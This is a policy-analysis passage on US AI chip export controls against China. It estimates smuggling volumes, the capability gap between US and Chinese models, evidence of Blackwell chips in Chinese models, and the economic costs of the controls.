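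The resale method estimates smuggling from sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and vendors advertise. Journalists have counted the vendors and asked how much they sell. For 2024, Epoch uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle values on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, for a total of 120,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch assumes that vendors handle about 82 percent of the trade, which raises the total to about 145,000. Its full model, which allows for a few very large sellers, gives 169,000 chips for 2024. For the whole period, the method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

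The two medians are close, and earlier estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk fall in the same range. But Epoch took its vendor counts and most of its sales figures from CNAS, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS total, so the agreement partly reflects shared data. The diversion method is the more independent check.

Both methods leave little doubt that smuggling is large. By Epoch's count, the compute in alleged cases alone equals a quarter of what China had made or legally imported. Smuggling rose from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to about 480,000 in 2025, partly because the H20 restriction of April 2025 sent buyers to the black market. A stricter rule can thus increase smuggling while reducing the total number of chips that China gets.

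### How far behind Chinese models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, so analysts can compare very different models. To measure how far China trails the United States, an analyst takes the highest Chinese score and finds out how long ago a US model first reached it. IFP's analysis of the index puts the gap at about six and a half months, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), and Epoch's own figure is about seven.

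Other measures give other answers. On Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one, the top US model scored 1,503 points in March 2026 and the top Chinese model 1,464. Stanford's AI Index reports this as a gap of 2.7 percent, which means little because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. The difference of 39 points is easier to interpret. On the usual formula for these ratings, people would prefer the US model in

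1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56 percent

of comparisons. Ordinary users would barely notice that. In hacking, by contrast, a joint US-UK assessment found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest US models. The Chinese lag is therefore small in conversation, about half a year on a broad set of tests and apparently larger in the skill that worries security officials most.

Forecasts point to a wider gap between US and Chinese models. Ahmed (2026) puts it at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But forecasts have been wrong before. RAND predicted in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that China would likely match US models that year, and in late 2026 it still lagged by about six months.

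### Why the gap alone proves little

US officials attribute Kimi K3's strength to restricted chips and to copying from Anthropic. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot, the model's developer, credits changes to its architecture and denies that the gains came from distillation. All three could have contributed, and no one can tell from the benchmark scores how much each did.

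A rough division is possible, because IFP's 16-to-1 ratio and 13-month lead already count Chinese rentals. Suppose the United States now stopped every rental and all smuggling, and Chinese labs lost compute in the same proportion as the country, about 44 percent. The ratio would rise to nearly 29, and the formula used earlier would give

13 × log(29) ÷ log(16) ≈ 16 months

Closing both leaks completely would then add about three months to the lead, while IFP estimates that distillation shortens it by six and a half months. Leakage therefore probably does less than distillation to keep the gap small, although it matters far more for how many users and AI agents Chinese companies can serve.

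ChinaTalk's claim that the Remote Access Rule causes a six-month delay is compatible with this, because its model estimates how much later Chinese compute reaches a given level and does not convert that delay into AI model quality. Each additional tenth of rented compute that the rule blocks adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay requires the rule to block roughly half of the rentals.

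Money also contributes to the gap. Heffernan cites forecasts that the big US cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, and their main Chinese counterparts about $102 billion. That 7.5-to-1 ratio alone would give a lead of about nine and a half months on the same formula. If so, most of the US lead would remain even with free trade in chips. This calculation overstates the role of money, because Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* similarly compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with $650 billion in one year from four US companies.

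### What the Blackwell traces show

In November 2026 Will DePue, who used to work at OpenAI, reported evidence that four Chinese labs built six leading models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes the evidence as traces in the models themselves. If DePue is right, the labs used chips that the United States has never licensed for China.

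The labs may have rented or smuggled the chips, which ChinaTalk says are the only possibilities, but a foreign subsidiary may also have bought some during the gap year. A fingerprint identifies the type of chip, but not who owned it or how many there were. The finding is good evidence that chips get past the controls, but it doesn't show how many came by each route.

It also counts against the idea that Chinese developers no longer need US hardware. Domestic chips are nonetheless getting close to supporting serious training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If those were 910Cs, they would equal about 37,500 H100s and could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three and a half months. Horinger could do it in seven weeks. Both estimates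 assume that Chinese chips reach 30 percent of their peak speed in a large cluster, as Nvidia's do.

That assumption needs testing. The same article analyzes leaked remarks in which DeepSeek's head, Liang, compares Huawei's systems with Nvidia's GB300 and describes DeepSeek's own computing infrastructure. DeepSeek is a good case to watch because it has trained strong models with unusually little compute. If it trains its next large model only on Huawei chips and the model keeps pace with US ones, the argument for chip controls will be considerably weaker. Running a finished model on Huawei chips would be a much smaller achievement, because serving users requires far less coordination between chips than training does.

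### The same facts, opposite conclusions

Supporters of the controls see China as a follower that depends on the United States. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that China is keeping up but could not do so without American help. On this view, the United States should close the remaining routes to that help. John Moolenaar's committee goes further and calls the controls highly effective because they have forced China into "increasingly desperate illicit procurement". Feith adds that Chinese AI companies acknowledge compute shortages.

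RAND argues that total compute determines how widely a country can use AI, so comparing the best models is the wrong measure. Some evidence supports this. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, and ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. But Chinese firms also give away most of their best models, which lowers their revenue however many chips they have.

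Critics start from the same six-month gap. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* holds that countries only months apart are effectively tied, and that their rates of progress matter more. Jensen Huang has argued that China already has enough compute, because AI work can be divided among many chips and China has plenty of energy to run them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that Huang's figure for Chinese chip production includes the simple chips in cars and washing machines. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese firms had largely overcome the curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

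Huawei and Huang both had a commercial interest in making these statements, since Huawei sells the substitutes and Huang wanted the sales. The Chinese companies that buy chips have been less optimistic. In November 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, admitted that the company's model training would slow, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage could get worse over the next two years. Both were speaking to investors, who punish that kind of news, so their admissions deserve more weight than a supplier's confidence.

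Some critics reject the premise of a contest. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a summary of an article in *Foreign Policy*, describes Beijing as judging success by how widely industry and the public use AI, with a target of 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Many of those uses need only small models. Chip controls could therefore achieve their own goals and still leave China's main project largely intact.

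### Telling a failure from a leak

Chip controls may have little effect because too many chips get through, even though denying them would slow Chinese AI. That is a reason to enforce the controls better. But if the effect is small because Chinese developers can manage without the chips, that is a reason to drop the controls. A small gap between US and Chinese models is compatible with either explanation, so other evidence is needed to tell which is true.

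| Evidence | If the control leaks | If the control fails | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of smuggled chips in China | Well above the maker's price | Close to the maker's price | 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price |
| Chips behind the best Chinese models | Mostly US-designed | Mostly Chinese | Blackwell traces in six models |
| Flagship models after a leak closes | Later | On schedule | Developers expect delays |

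The prices are the most informative of these so far, because buyers wouldn't pay double for a chip they could easily do without. A falling premium would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that smugglers had become more efficient or that Huawei's chips had become good enough.

The Remote Access Rule provides a natural experiment. It took effect on a known date, and Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Lin quotes, expects it to affect developers differently because Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on data centers abroad. If their large models are delayed while those of less dependent developers are not, the difference is a fair measure of how much rented compute helped. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if it loses all its overseas compute.

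US companies are cracking down on distillation at the same time, which complicates the comparison. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests separating the two effects by looking at which releases are delayed. Copied outputs help mainly with post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks, so losing them should delay the smaller updates between major releases. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, needs big clusters, so losing rented chips should delay the major releases themselves. Researchers also have to allow for delays that began earlier. The Chinese lab Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and was already behind schedule a week after the rule took effect, so the rule can't explain the whole delay, even if it pushes the release into 2027.

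The most useful missing number is the total compute that each Chinese parent company rents from all operators. Each operator's billing records already contain part of that total. BIS could also publish deliveries under each license, as the House committee published approvals, and ask sellers to match serial numbers to chips found in China. Developers' own records of which chips trained each model would answer the most questions, but nobody can compel Chinese labs to produce them.

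Officials also need a target. In a December 2025 letter to Howard Lutnick, Moolenaar proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10 percent of US capacity. Enforcing that cap would require someone to keep a current tally of the compute China gets through each route, and critics could use the cap to judge whether the controls had failed.

### What the controls cost

Nvidia quickly replaced most of the H20 sales it lost, according to its accounts. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, H20 sales fell by $4 billion and Nvidia sold none in China. Its revenue from data center processors was still $33.8 billion, only 1 percent less than the quarter before, so sales of its other processors must have grown by about $3.7 billion.

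According to CNAS (2026), chips were still scarce in 2026, and chip production had become the limit on building data centers. Nvidia would therefore lose money mostly in the future, if customers settle on Huawei's products. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that Chinese regulators have told new data center projects with state funding to use only domestic chips, and that Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market. Nvidia might have lost many of its Chinese buyers even without US controls.

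US cloud companies lose rental income too. Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November 2026 after US officials raised concerns. At the price of Tencent's deal in Japan, $1.2 billion for 15,000 chips, the lease would be worth about $8 billion, though the chips and terms may have differed. Oracle can probably find other tenants while compute is scarce. The government also loses a little, because President Trump set its share of H200 sales at 25 percent. Its share of $2.4 billion in sales would be $600 million, more than BIS's budget request for 2027.

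The controls affect supply chains more widely than the revenue figures suggest. Because of the November rules for foundries, TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually, but the agency has been processing licenses more slowly. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea bear part of the cost, as do phone buyers with no connection to AI labs, and no public estimate totals these losses.
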